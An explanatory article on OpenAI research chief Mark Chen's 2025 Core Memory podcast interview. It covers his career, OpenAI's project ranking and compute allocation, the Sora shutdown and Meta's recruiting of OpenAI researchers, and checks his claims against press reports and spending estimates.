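# Mark Chen's 2025 interview on Ashlee Vance's Core Memory podcast

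## The interview, Mark Chen's career and the surviving record

Mark Chen is the chief research officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 1 December 2025 the journalist Ashlee Vance published a 98-minute conversation with him as episode 46 of the podcast *Core Memory*. They discussed how OpenAI picks its research projects, attempts by Facebook's parent company Meta to hire OpenAI's staff, Chen's route into the field and where AI models were heading. The episode is titled *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) on YouTube and *OpenAI's Research Chief On The Soup Wars, Poker And The Next Models* (2025) in the podcast feed. A few days before the conversation, Google had released Gemini 3, a direct competitor to OpenAI's models, which gave Chen's staff and the people he hoped to hire fresh reason to wonder whether OpenAI was still ahead. Vance raised the release more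 than once.

Vance has reported on science and technology for about two decades, for outlets including The Economist, The New York Times and Bloomberg Businessweek, and wrote a best-selling biography of Elon Musk. According to his programme description in *Core Memory*, he has also made an Emmy-nominated television show and produced films for HBO and Netflix.

Much of what Chen said assumes some knowledge of how companies build language models. "Compute" means the processing power, mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), that developers use to train, test and run these models. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which developers feed a neural network a very large body of text and other data. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the real continuation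 more probable. Researchers score the result by its perplexity, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options remaining at each step (formally, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the real text).

Chen explained the limits of that number when Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, interviewed him for Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 7*. Researchers can forecast a model's perplexity from its scale, he said, but not which abilities will come with it. Nobody knew in advance that GPT-2's perplexity would be low enough for it to write coherent paragraphs, or that GPT-4's would be low enough for it to do well in college-level exams.

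Post-training shapes a pre-trained model's behaviour and skills, for instance by turning a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it use more compute on hard questions than on easy ones. Chen told Haas that the main attraction was needing less data. He said drug discovery will never have as much text as the internet, but reasoning methods let a model reach the same level of ability with less.

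### From Bell Labs to OpenAI

Chen told his life story twice in 2025, first to Haas and five months later to Vance. The Haas episode came out on 25 June, according to the listing for Tech Unheard's *Mark Chen* (2025). The two accounts agree on nearly everything, but neither independently confirms the other because both come from Chen. A short speaker biography published by MIT Technology Review in 2023 fills in some of the dates and firms.

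His parents worked at Bell Labs, the research laboratory in New Jersey, and the family regularly talked about puzzles at dinner. His father then moved the family to the West Coast to work on a startup, and from there they went to Taiwan. Chen remembered the change as a shock, with uniforms, a stricter teaching style and, as he told Vance, barbed wire around the school. He told Haas that he rebelled for half a year and then came to love the place. He told Vance he stayed four years, but told Haas that he arrived at "probably 12 or 13" and did all of high school there, which would normally take longer. The discrepancy doesn't affect the rest of the interview, but it is typical of how precise his recollections are.

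He took part in mathematics contests at school and graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2012 with a degree in mathematics with computer science. He said his contemporaries included Jacob Steinhardt, who now works at the AI research organisation Transluce, and Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI. He came to programming late, when a roommate talked him into his first coding class, and he admitted to Vance that, as a mathematician, he had looked down on anything less pure. Chen corrected Vance's assumption that he had competed in programming for MIT, explaining that he took up contests only after graduating, to see his college friends online every weekend.

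Chen had planned on theoretical computer science until he interned at Jane Street, a trading firm, in his final year. He told Haas that he then worked for a couple of years at a hedge fund and a couple more as a partner in a high-frequency trading firm, where computers trade within fractions of a second. The work suited him intellectually. Profit was a test that nobody could fake, and he says it taught him to run honest experiments.

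He gave two reasons for leaving. The first was secrecy. A trader who discovers something has a strong incentive to hide it, even from colleagues, and Chen found that people inside the firm did not trust each other much. The second was that the work had so little effect outside the industry. After four or five years he was competing against the same firms, all of them slightly faster, and he could not see that this had changed the world. He told Haas almost the same thing about the competitors, and added that joining OpenAI, then a nonprofit, was partly a reaction against a very materialistic world.

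While Chen was finding reasons to leave finance, he also became interested in AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves that expert players found original. Chen did not play Go and had not been reading AI research, but he wanted to know how a program could do something that looked creative. In the evenings after work, he set out to reproduce an earlier DeepMind result, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. For each situation, the network estimates how much future score each joystick action will bring, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It then corrects that estimate using the points it won plus the network's estimate for the next situation. After training on millions of frames, the program outscored human players in many of the games.

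Chen still recommends the exercise. He told Vance that AI is a "very shallow" field compared with theoretical physics or mathematics, and that a newcomer who spends three to six months reproducing one such result can get close to the frontier. His own case is some evidence for that, though he was an unusual newcomer because he had already done years of quantitative work. According to the MIT Technology Review biography, he built machine-learning algorithms for trading in equities and futures. He told Haas that by 2017 or 2018 he was looking at neural networks in his finance job as well.

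Chen joined OpenAI in 2018. Vance guessed that it had about 50 people then, and Chen answered that it was "much closer to 20". His memory is the only source for that figure; Haas called the company much smaller then but gave no number. Chen told Haas in the earlier interview that he started as a resident, a trainee post for people without a doctorate in the field, although Vance had the impression that he held an important position from his first day. Chen said that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, took a chance on him and taught him machine learning. He also said that he had been somewhat sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Watching successive models improve changed his mind.

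The research that established Chen's reputation began with images. Image GPT, a project he told Haas he is still very proud of, applied the kind of network OpenAI used for text to pictures, treating pixels like words. Other researchers were then using quite different designs to generate images. If one network could handle both, a developer could train it on text and pictures together and let users describe the image they wanted. DALL-E, OpenAI's text-to-image system, is based on this idea, and Chen led the team that built it. He also led the development of Codex, a model for writing computer code (OpenAI later reused the name for a coding agent), and the team that gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images.

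By 2023 Chen was head of frontiers research, responsible for reasoning and for models that combine text and images. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced Chen's expanded role as chief research officer on 24 March 2025, in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025). Altman asked him to advance the science, in both safety and capability, and to "tightly integrate research and product development". The second task bears on Chen's claim to Vance that OpenAI is at its core a pure research company. Chen still held the post on 30 September 2026, when *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised his new interview with MIT Technology Review.

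Alongside his job, Chen is one of the coaches of the United States team for the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school students. Each country sends four students, who get five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Chen started by writing problems for the USA Computing Olympiad, the national competition, and later moved on to coaching. He told Vance that the students motivate themselves, so a coach mostly helps with strategy and morale, including teaching them not to dwell on a bad hour. He sees managing researchers as the same task, except that their bad periods last months.

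### What survives of the conversation

The freely available text of the interview is a software-generated transcript from the website CEOInterviews.AI. It has timestamps and is good enough to follow the argument, but it has several kinds of errors, the worst of them in names. Vance recalls a competitive programming star called "Kennedy", who is almost certainly Gennady Korotkevich, and Scott Wu of the AI company Cognition appears as "Woo". The site lists three speakers but labels only two, and its list of Vance's questions includes one from a sponsor's advertisement.

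Swapped speaker labels are a bigger problem because they can attribute a remark to the wrong person. Early on, Vance asks whether Chen cooked the soup he took to people he was recruiting from Meta. The software attributes to Vance the reply that a certain restaurant's soup is "probably better than any soup I could cook", which only makes sense as part of Chen's answer. *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’* (Roytburg, 2025), a Fortune article published two days after the episode, attributes the exchange to Chen and names the restaurant as Daeho, which the transcript spells "Dejo".

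Fortune's version also differs from the transcript in one important phrase. In the transcript, Chen says he has never heard anyone say that Meta will reach AGI first, even among people "who have left for Meta". Roytburg quotes him as referring to people who "have offers from Meta". The transcript's wording would be the stronger claim, since people who had already moved would have a reason to believe in their new employer. Either the reporter or the transcription program could have misheard, so the only way to know which he said is to check the recording. Even Arm's published transcript of its own programme has errors, including "codecs" for Codex.

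The recording starts in the middle of the recruiting story, and Vance doesn't welcome Chen until four and a half minutes in, so the producers very probably moved the opening forward from later in the conversation. They may also have cut material. Core Memory describes "almost two hours" with Chen, while the published episode is 98 minutes long, although that could just be generous rounding.

The free transcript ends at 40:52, while Chen is describing his arrival at OpenAI, and reading the other 132 exchanges requires signing in. The only public record of the remaining hour is a few of Vance's questions and a summary in the podcast listing. Vance asks about pre-training, whether more compute is about to bring another jump in ability, and whether 500 is the right number of researchers. The summary also lists hardware design, alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users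 intend) and the "blip", OpenAI's nickname for the days in November 2023 when its board removed Altman and then took him back. Neither source includes Chen's answers, so his views on these topics can't be inferred from them.

### How far to trust what he said

Vance was a friendly interviewer. He had known Chen for a couple of years, and they had been at the same private event. He mostly asked Chen to describe things and seldom pressed him for evidence. The reliability of Chen's statements therefore depends largely on what he was in a position to know and what he stood to gain.

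Chen is the best available source on his own job, including the spreadsheet of some 300 projects that he and a colleague rank every month or two. His account can establish how OpenAI's leaders rank projects and what they want the ranking to achieve. It is weaker evidence that they do it well, and his round numbers call for the same caution as his count of 20 employees. His staff would also be listening, and he told Vance that a leader has to state priorities clearly and explicitly.

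Chen had a stake in what he said about Meta. OpenAI and Meta were bidding for the same small group of researchers, and he said openly that he wanted to tell the story from OpenAI's side. He was well placed to know some of it, such as which of the people reporting to him Meta had approached. Whether Meta's campaign as a whole had failed is a matter of judgement, and saying that it had helped him keep and hire people. His concession that Meta was bound to get someone with a budget that size deserves more weight, because it did not help him.

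His statements about models were harder for a listener in December 2025 to judge. Chen said that OpenAI had unreleased models as good as Gemini 3 and would release them soon, but nobody outside the company could inspect them. He had better access than almost anyone and an obvious motive to sound confident. A year later, readers can check some of what he said against the public record. Release dates make "soon" easy to check, but whether the models were "as good as" Gemini 3 depends on which benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models, one picks. Chen himself warned Vance that benchmarks "only tell you so much".

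## First-hand testimony: how OpenAI chooses research projects and shares out compute

Chen told Vance on Core Memory that he has two main duties: setting priorities for OpenAI's researchers and answering for whether they deliver. He and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, rank about 300 projects listed in a spreadsheet. Every one to two months, they try to understand each project "as best as we can". They communicate the ranking to a research staff of about 500, partly in words and partly through the compute they give each project. Chen admitted that people try to get around these allocations with "backroom deals" for GPUs.

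The two men can give each project little time. Spending an hour on each of 300 projects would take seven and a half 40-hour weeks, and the next review is due after four to nine weeks. Even ten minutes each would take 50 hours. (This rough calculation is not Chen's.) They must therefore rely heavily on summaries and on what they already know of the company's research plan. They can quickly judge a project that clearly serves the plan, but an unfamiliar idea takes longer to explain, so it probably does worse under this procedure even if nobody intends that.

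In June 2026, Chen explained in more detail how he chooses among the 300 projects, in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). He said that each research organisation ties three to five bets into the main plan. Leaders assign large blocks of compute to those bets, then give managers flexible pools to spend on other work they believe in. He named three areas: pre-training, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task), and alignment with post-training. Three to five bets from each would make nine to fifteen, so managers presumably decide what happens to most of the 300. Chen also said OpenAI was trying "a little bit more directive compute allocation", which suggests that leaders were deciding more than before. He insisted that researchers can still overturn their leaders' views with hard evidence, and that many parts of the plan began this way,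 but he gave no example.

He and Pachocki had described the plan's goal nine months earlier in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They want to build an automated researcher, an AI that discovers new ideas by itself. They measure progress partly by how long a model can work on a problem without going off track, which they then put at one to five hours of reasoning. This goal makes a list of 300 projects easier to rank, because the two men can judge very different projects by whether they would help a model plan further ahead or remember more.

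Chen told Vance that his first criterion for a project is whether it might lead to the next paradigm, meaning a new way of building models that opens up a line of improvements. He contrasted this with an incremental update that puts OpenAI ahead of a rival for a few weeks. He said that reproducing other laboratories' results, or catching up with them on benchmarks, is not OpenAI's "bread and butter". He argued that whoever finds a paradigm first understands the research directions around it and so gets to shape what follows.

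Chen also thinks leaders should refuse projects openly. He said the hardest decisions are those where OpenAI cannot fund something right now, and that anything outside the priorities has to be "clearly number two". Vance compared the review to page-one meetings at The New York Times, where everyone had worked for weeks on a story and believed theirs was the most important. He asked how Chen avoided simply being talked into things. Chen agreed that it was difficult but did not really answer.

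### Exploration and training compute

Chen said OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for "training the actual artifact", the model it releases, and he expected this to surprise most people. Outside estimates support his claim, although the comparison depends heavily on what counts as exploration.

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had spent its compute budget in 2024. It started from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which put training at $3 billion, inference (running the models for users) at $1.8 billion, and research at $1 billion after spreading the cost over several years. Epoch assumed that "several" meant two, which makes research spending for 2024 $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) spending $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training run behind each released model. For GPT-4.5, for instance,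 it multiplied the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price of a chip ($1.50 to $3 an hour). The final runs together came to about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total.

The inputs are uncertain, and the last quarter was a projection because the investor documents date from September 2024. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the answer. Multiplying the highest of those figures for GPT-4.5 gives about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of R&D spending. Denain and Wu (2026) pointed out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that money is an imperfect measure of computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does. But to close the gap, a dollar spent on everything else would have to buy only a ninth as much computation as a dollar spent on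 final runs.

It is harder to know what the other 90% paid for. Denain and Wu mention experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that companies never release. Some of this work prepares for a planned model and could reasonably count as part of training it. OpenAI apparently listed more spending under "training" than under "research" in the investor documents, although outsiders do not know how it separated the two. Still, if "training the actual artifact" means the final run, Chen is very probably right, because exploration in the strict sense would need to account for only a little over $500 million of the remaining $4.5 billion.

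Chen also said that exploration sets OpenAI apart, but the evidence supports this claim less well. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Companies that can learn from the leaders ought to need fewer experiments. MiniMax's figure fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A company can also spend most of its compute on experiments without looking for a new paradigm.

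### The bet on reasoning models

Chen's best evidence that OpenAI looks for new paradigms is its bet on reasoning models, which he said began more than two years before the interview. He said the bet was "very unpopular" at the time. Pre-training and post-training were both working, and people wondered why OpenAI should invest in anything else.

OpenAI bet that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Either Chen or Pachocki (the a16z transcript does not reliably distinguish them) recalled that OpenAI had worked on reinforcement learning long before it had language models. Its researchers had struggled to find a realistic environment for it, and had considered simulating an island where AI systems would learn to cooperate and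 compete. Language models solved that problem because pre-training had given them a detailed grasp of human language to build on.

Chen told Latent Space that Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever were among those with the conviction to start, and that getting the whole company behind the idea took "a lot of steering". OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in 2024. Other laboratories now build reasoning models too, so OpenAI's leaders can fairly say they were right to back an unpopular idea.

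The story is weaker evidence for the review of 300 projects. Chen credits a few senior people who insisted, and he doesn't mention a ranking. He also picked the example knowing how it turned out. A fair test of OpenAI's judgement would include the bets that failed and the proposals it refused, and he listed neither for Vance.

Vance then brought up Elon Musk's view that AI companies should drop the word "researcher" because the work is all engineering. Chen largely agreed. A company that ranks research above engineering has "already lost the game", he said, because so much of the work of building a large model is making small technical gains. Engineers speed up the kernels, the small programs that run on each GPU, and make sure the numerical calculations work. Without them, OpenAI could not train on as many GPUs as it does.

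The a16z interview contains a good argument for the same view. A software bug can go unnoticed for months and invalidate every experiment, so finding one can be a breakthrough for a whole research programme. A bug can also mislead whoever ranks the projects, because a good idea with a bug in its code looks just like a bad one.

Chen won't rank engineers and researchers, but he does think the jobs differ. He told Latent Space that engineers can often follow patterns known to work, whereas researchers have to choose a direction when the way forward is unclear and then persuade others to follow. Some good researchers have a vast number of ideas, many of them bad, and produce a phenomenal one just as Chen is starting to doubt them. Others are very good at carrying out a clear plan, and a review every month or two probably suits them better.

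### Whether good research pays for itself

Vance suggested that technology companies tend to cut research as they mature and focus on profit instead. Chen replied that putting research first is "the best head fake" for creating value. A head fake is a sporting feint in which a player looks one way and goes the other. He meant that a company that wins at research will find it easy to make money, while one that focuses on money can get lost in it.

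Reasoning models are a fair example in Chen's favour, but coding is a counterexample. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had always had the best results in programming competitions but had not invested enough in making its models usable on real, messy code. It fell behind Anthropic there, and a team began working seriously on the gaps only around the middle of 2025. Brockman says that OpenAI has since caught up. He also called making the technology broadly useful "the much easier part, in some sense", which is close to Chen's view, although OpenAI still had to do that work and Anthropic did it first.

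In a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued instead that the company's advantage now lies in the habits of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. If she is right, OpenAI has a commercial reason to move resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that the company was doing this.

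### Jerry Tworek and the refused requests

Jerry Tworek, one of the people who left, had worked on the reasoning project from its early days as "Q*" to o1. He joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and announced his departure on 5 January 2026. A few days later he recorded his own Core Memory interview, *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He said that high-risk, pioneering work had become hard to do as OpenAI grew more conservative, and that the large AI companies had all changed in the same way.

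The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* lists several reasons Tworek gave. Companies must always look strong to keep their users and justify what they spend on GPUs. Teams have fixed responsibilities, so research that cuts across them is hard to pursue. Pay is so high that researchers avoid risky projects that might lose them their jobs. Tworek wants to explore alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, and to work on continual learning, where a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows.

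The Financial Times reported that researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, and that those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. A former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". Chen's phrase "clearly number two" describes much the same policy from the leadership's side. People close to Tworek said that the leadership had turned down his requests for compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki, who disagreed with his scientific approach and thought language models were more promising.

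Chen rejected the newspaper's account, saying that long-term, foundational research still received "the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of bottom-up projects. This was a broader claim than the one he had made to Vance, which compared exploration only with training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Long-term research could have taken most of the total only by using nearly all of the R&D half, leaving almost nothing for training the models that OpenAI released. Chen's statement is much more plausible if he meant most of the research compute. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, so its leaders were refusing these projects while they had far more compute to share out than a year earlier.

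Chen and Tworek seem to mean different things by exploration. OpenAI can devote a lot of resources to new ways of training language models and still have little left for someone who wants to replace those models. Chen doesn't dismiss Tworek's goal. In June 2026 he said many people were working towards the ability to learn lessons from one task and apply them to later ones. But he also told Latent Space that there were new bets to make, "but probably not that many", because he expected models to take over more of the research. That is a coherent reason for exploring fewer ideas, and it makes Tworek's complaint easier to believe.

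Tworek also had a stake, since he had just left and wanted to pursue his ideas elsewhere. His case still complicates Chen's argument, because Pachocki had championed reasoning when it was unpopular and then turned down a researcher who had helped to make it work. Both decisions may have been sound, but the success of the first is weak evidence for the second.

### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing Sora, its video generator, six months after launching the app. It also gave up a $1 billion deal with Disney to bring the company's characters to Sora, according to Business Today's *I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026). Altman described the closure as a choice about where to concentrate resources, including compute. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) emphasised financial reasons more, reporting that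 Sora was unprofitable and used a lot of energy, and that OpenAI was heading towards a possible stock-market listing.

Altman and Brockman discussed the decision with Vance in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. According to Jeff (2026), in *OpenAI Founders Podcast*, on the blog of a company that sells AI agent software, Brockman gave two reasons: the model behind Sora was separate from the GPT series, and creative expression did not belong among the core products OpenAI wanted to deliver in the next 3 to 12 months. In a remark quoted in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*, Altman said he often wanted to do more things and Brockman would ask, "Is this the most important thing?"

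Brockman explained the technical reason more fully to Kantrowitz. He called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" and said that a company short of compute could hardly sustain two branches. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generation because it runs on the GPT architecture. The company's top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and it did not have enough compute even for those two. Brockman said the pain of allocating compute "goes up, not down, over time".

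Most of this matches what Chen had told Vance. OpenAI's leaders ranked their options, rejected a popular one, and said so publicly. The 3-to-12-month horizon fits his account less well, because it is a test for products, and a new paradigm could easily fail it. Video might lead to a new paradigm, because a model that predicts it has to capture something of how physical objects behave, and some researchers expect more from that approach than from text. Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, and Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes".

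He added that OpenAI was continuing the Sora research for use in robotics, so it had dropped the product but kept at least some of the science. That supports Chen's claim that the company protects research. But the Sora team had felt neglected well before the closure. Sources told the Financial Times, in the report carried by The Irish Times in February, that the team was short of resources because its work seemed less relevant to ChatGPT.

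## What Chen said about Meta's recruiting, and how the press reported it

A researcher who couldn't get compute at OpenAI in 2025 could work elsewhere, and Meta was making some of the largest offers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was trying to catch up in AI. That June he brought in Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, through a $14.3 billion deal and put him in charge of a new "superintelligence" team. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of the month Zuckerberg had sent his staff a memo naming 11 top researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

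Chen thought the press had told this story from one side. He complained to Vance about talk of a "unidirectional flow of talent" to Meta, but he hedged several of his own claims:

- He thinks Meta approached half of his direct reports before it had hired anyone from OpenAI, and they all declined.
- If Meta has "something like $10 billion" a year to spend on talent, it is going to get someone.
- Zuckerberg delivered soup by hand to people he wanted from OpenAI, and Chen thinks he cooked it himself. Chen has since taken restaurant soup to people he was recruiting from Meta.
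- OpenAI does not match Meta's offers dollar for dollar, and Chen has told his staff so.
- He isn't trying to keep everyone. He wants to know who the key people are, keep those, and rely on OpenAI's ability to develop new researchers.

The first claim is weak because it covers only the period "before they hired anyone." If Meta had not yet hired anyone from OpenAI, then nobody there had left for Meta, whether or not they reported to Chen. We do learn that Meta started near the top and had no early success, but not whether any of the same people left later.

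Chen had made a much stronger version of the claim in September 2025, at the investment firm Anti Fund's summit. In the recording, which Geoffrey Woo published as *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit* (2025), he said Meta went to "every single one" of his direct reports and they all said no. Both versions could be true if Meta approached half of them before its first hire and the rest over the summer. He may also have exaggerated to a friendly audience and been more careful with Vance. He didn't say either time how many direct reports he has, so "half" could be three people or ten.

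### What changed in the retelling

Two days after the episode came out, Fortune published Roytburg's article and the financial news service Benzinga published *Meta Tried Poaching Talent Largely Unsuccessfully, Says OpenAI Exec* (2025). Both articles attributed the story to Chen but dropped some of his hedges.

| Subject | Core Memory transcript | Roytburg | Benzinga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reports | Meta went after half "before they hired anyone from OpenAI", he thinks | Meta pursued half, with no time limit | Quotes the time limit |
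| Meta's budget | "If they have something like $10 billion" a year | "A $10 billion war chest" | Around $10 billion a year, without the "if" |
| Who made the soup | "I think he hand-cooked the soup" | Zuckerberg "hand-cooked" it | Zuckerberg cooked it himself |
| Cooking class for Chen's staff | Something he has "thought of" for his next offsite | Chen is planning one | No mention |
| Who has never told him Meta will reach AGI first | People who "have left for Meta" | People who "have offers from Meta" | No mention |

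The missing time limit matters most. Without it, readers would think Meta spent months trying to hire half of Chen's senior staff and got none of them. Chen said something close to that in September, but he didn't say it to Vance. Roytburg probably shortened a clumsy sentence without noticing that cutting the clause changed its meaning.

Chen's $10 billion figure was a guess about a rival's budget, which he used to argue that a company with that much money will always recruit someone. It looks high for recruits alone. Benzinga reported that Meta had hired more than 50 people from rival companies, with packages reportedly as high as $100 million. If 50 people had each received the maximum, the total would be $5 billion, and packages of this kind often pay out over several years. Chen didn't say what the figure covered, but it is more plausible if it includes the pay of Meta's existing AI staff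 or deals like the one for Scale AI.

Press reports had already dropped the qualifications on the $100 million figure in much the same way. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of that size, Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" about the offers, according to Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’*. Bosworth confirmed that a few senior hires were getting extremely large packages, but not as cash bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who left, called his own reported bonus "fake news", as Axios noted in *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Fortune's own report at the end of June called the $100 million offers "rumored". In December,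 Roytburg listed "$100 million signing bonuses" without qualification as an earlier stage of the recruiting war.

Benzinga didn't quote the remark about AGI, so its article can't establish the wording. Even the transcript's version is weak evidence, because people who have just resigned rarely tell their old boss that he is going to lose.

Chen didn't explain how he knew about Zuckerberg's soup. Presumably somebody who received it told him, which would make him a decent source that it was delivered but a poorer one that Zuckerberg cooked it. By June 2026 he had stopped hedging too. When the Latent Space host asked whether Zuckerberg had really made soup to poach researchers, Chen called it "absolutely a true story". He then said he had taken soup to "our own researchers", whereas he had told Vance it was for people he was recruiting from Meta. He may well have done both, since he countered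 the soup deliveries to "court and retain" talent, according to Core Memory's programme description.

### The memo of June 2025

Chen had sounded much less relaxed while people were leaving. In a memo to OpenAI's staff, which the magazine WIRED soon obtained, he wrote that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". VnExpress' *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* dates the memo to 28 June 2025. Axios reported that four researchers had signed with Meta the day before, and that four others had left within the previous few days.

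The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* describes the rest of the memo. Chen wrote that he, Altman and other leaders were working "around the clock" to talk to people with offers, and that OpenAI was revising pay ("recalibrating comp") and introducing new incentives to stay. He said he would fight to keep everyone with an offer, but not "at the price of fairness to others".

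Seven other leaders added messages. One told staff to push back if Meta pressured them with "exploding offers", which lapse unless the candidate accepts quickly. OpenAI was about to pause most of its work for a week so staff could rest, and another leader warned that Meta would use the break to rush them into deciding alone.

The line about fairness is similar to what Chen later told Vance about not matching Meta's offers. But he wrote "I'll fight to keep every one of you" in the memo and told Vance that "the game is not to retain every single person". He may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may never have expected to keep everyone and wrote what anxious staff needed to read. He wanted the memo to persuade people with offers to turn them down. It is still better evidence than the interview of how serious the losses seemed at the time, because he wrote it while they were happening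 and for colleagues rather than the public.

The departures continued, and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* that more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit in the two months to 26 July. That September, Chen said he had 400 or 500 research staff. A dozen people would equal about 3% of that number, even if all of them had worked in research, so on numbers alone he is right that Meta did not empty OpenAI's research group.

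The list of researchers who left for Meta is more awkward for Chen. Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had helped to set up OpenAI's Zurich office. Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren, Shuchao Bi and Shengjia Zhao had worked on important models, including o1 and o3. Zuckerberg made Zhao chief scientist of the new lab, and said Zhao had been its lead scientist "from day one". Zhao was a co-author of the original ChatGPT paper and one of just over 20 people listed as "foundational" researchers on o1. He had therefore helped to make reasoning models work, and Chen cited OpenAI's bet on reasoning to Vance as proof of the company's judgement.

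### Who counts as top talent

Chen told Vance OpenAI had been "fairly good about protecting our top talent". In September he had said the company had kept "all senior leadership". Altman had said in mid-June that none of OpenAI's "best people" had taken Meta's offers, and within about two weeks eight researchers had left.

Altman's remark may have been true on the day he made it. Chen's later statements are true without exception only if Zhao was not top talent and Yu, who had led OpenAI's Perception team according to Fortune (2025), was not senior leadership. But Cheng Lu, a developer at OpenAI, called the departure of Yu, Ren, Bi and Zhao a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted.

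Nobody outside OpenAI can show that Chen is wrong, because he decides who belongs to the group and can do so after seeing who left. This can distort the result even if he is honest, because people naturally think a little less of colleagues who have gone to a competitor and notice how good the remaining ones are. He also told the September audience that he had stopped hiring earlier that quarter and asked managers to "manage out your people", and that OpenAI was "strategic about the people who like to go to other labs". A research chief who wants some of his staff to leave can count almost any departure as one he was willing to accept.

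A fair test needs a list made before Meta's campaign began, such as the 2024 credits for o1. An outsider could count how many of the foundational researchers on that list still worked at OpenAI on the day of the interview. Zhao's departure means that not all of them did, but losing a handful out of 20-odd would fit "fairly good" quite well. Chen's direct reports in May 2025 are another such group, because their names are on record, even if only OpenAI can look them up. This makes his September claim about them, which has no time limit, potentially the most informative thing he said on the subject, and outsiders could check it if he named them.

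### Money and belief

Chen told Vance that the people who stayed at OpenAI were happy to do so even though Meta had offered them several times what they earned there. He said this gave him "so much conviction" that they believed in OpenAI's research.

Faith in OpenAI's research was probably one reason its staff turned down Meta. In *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction*, Erin Woo found that sought-after researchers considered more than the highest offer, and quoted the question "Why would you go to a less advanced lab just for money?" But Woo also noted that OpenAI's valuation had risen from less than $20 billion to $260 billion in four years. A researcher who had held shares for that long could turn down Meta and still expect to become very rich. Chen said people "believe in the upside", which could refer to the share price as easily as to the research. OpenAI was also revising its pay at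 the time, so the pay gap he mentioned may have been smaller than the one his staff faced in June.

Access to computing power may also have persuaded some researchers to stay. Chen told the Anti Fund audience that the hype about researchers changing labs was only the first level of the game, and that the "real battle" was over compute and energy, because even very good researchers can't be productive without more compute than their competitors have.

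OpenAI has also used money to attract people. In January 2026 several employees left Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with people there told Fortune (2026) that some were being offered "insane packages" to return to OpenAI, and that money was the main reason for the departures. The claim rests on one anonymous source, though apparently a well-placed one. Chen's policy of not matching Meta's offers may apply to his current staff but not to people he wants back.

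### Meta's side and later moves

Neither of the December articles includes a response from Meta. Wang could have given one in May 2026, when he appeared on Vance's podcast in the episode *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). The episode description lists Zuckerberg's soup deliveries and Meta's pay packages among the topics, but doesn't give Wang's answers. It also names Zhao among the leading figures in Meta's AI hierarchy, so the most prominent of the researchers who left OpenAI was apparently still at Meta almost a year later.

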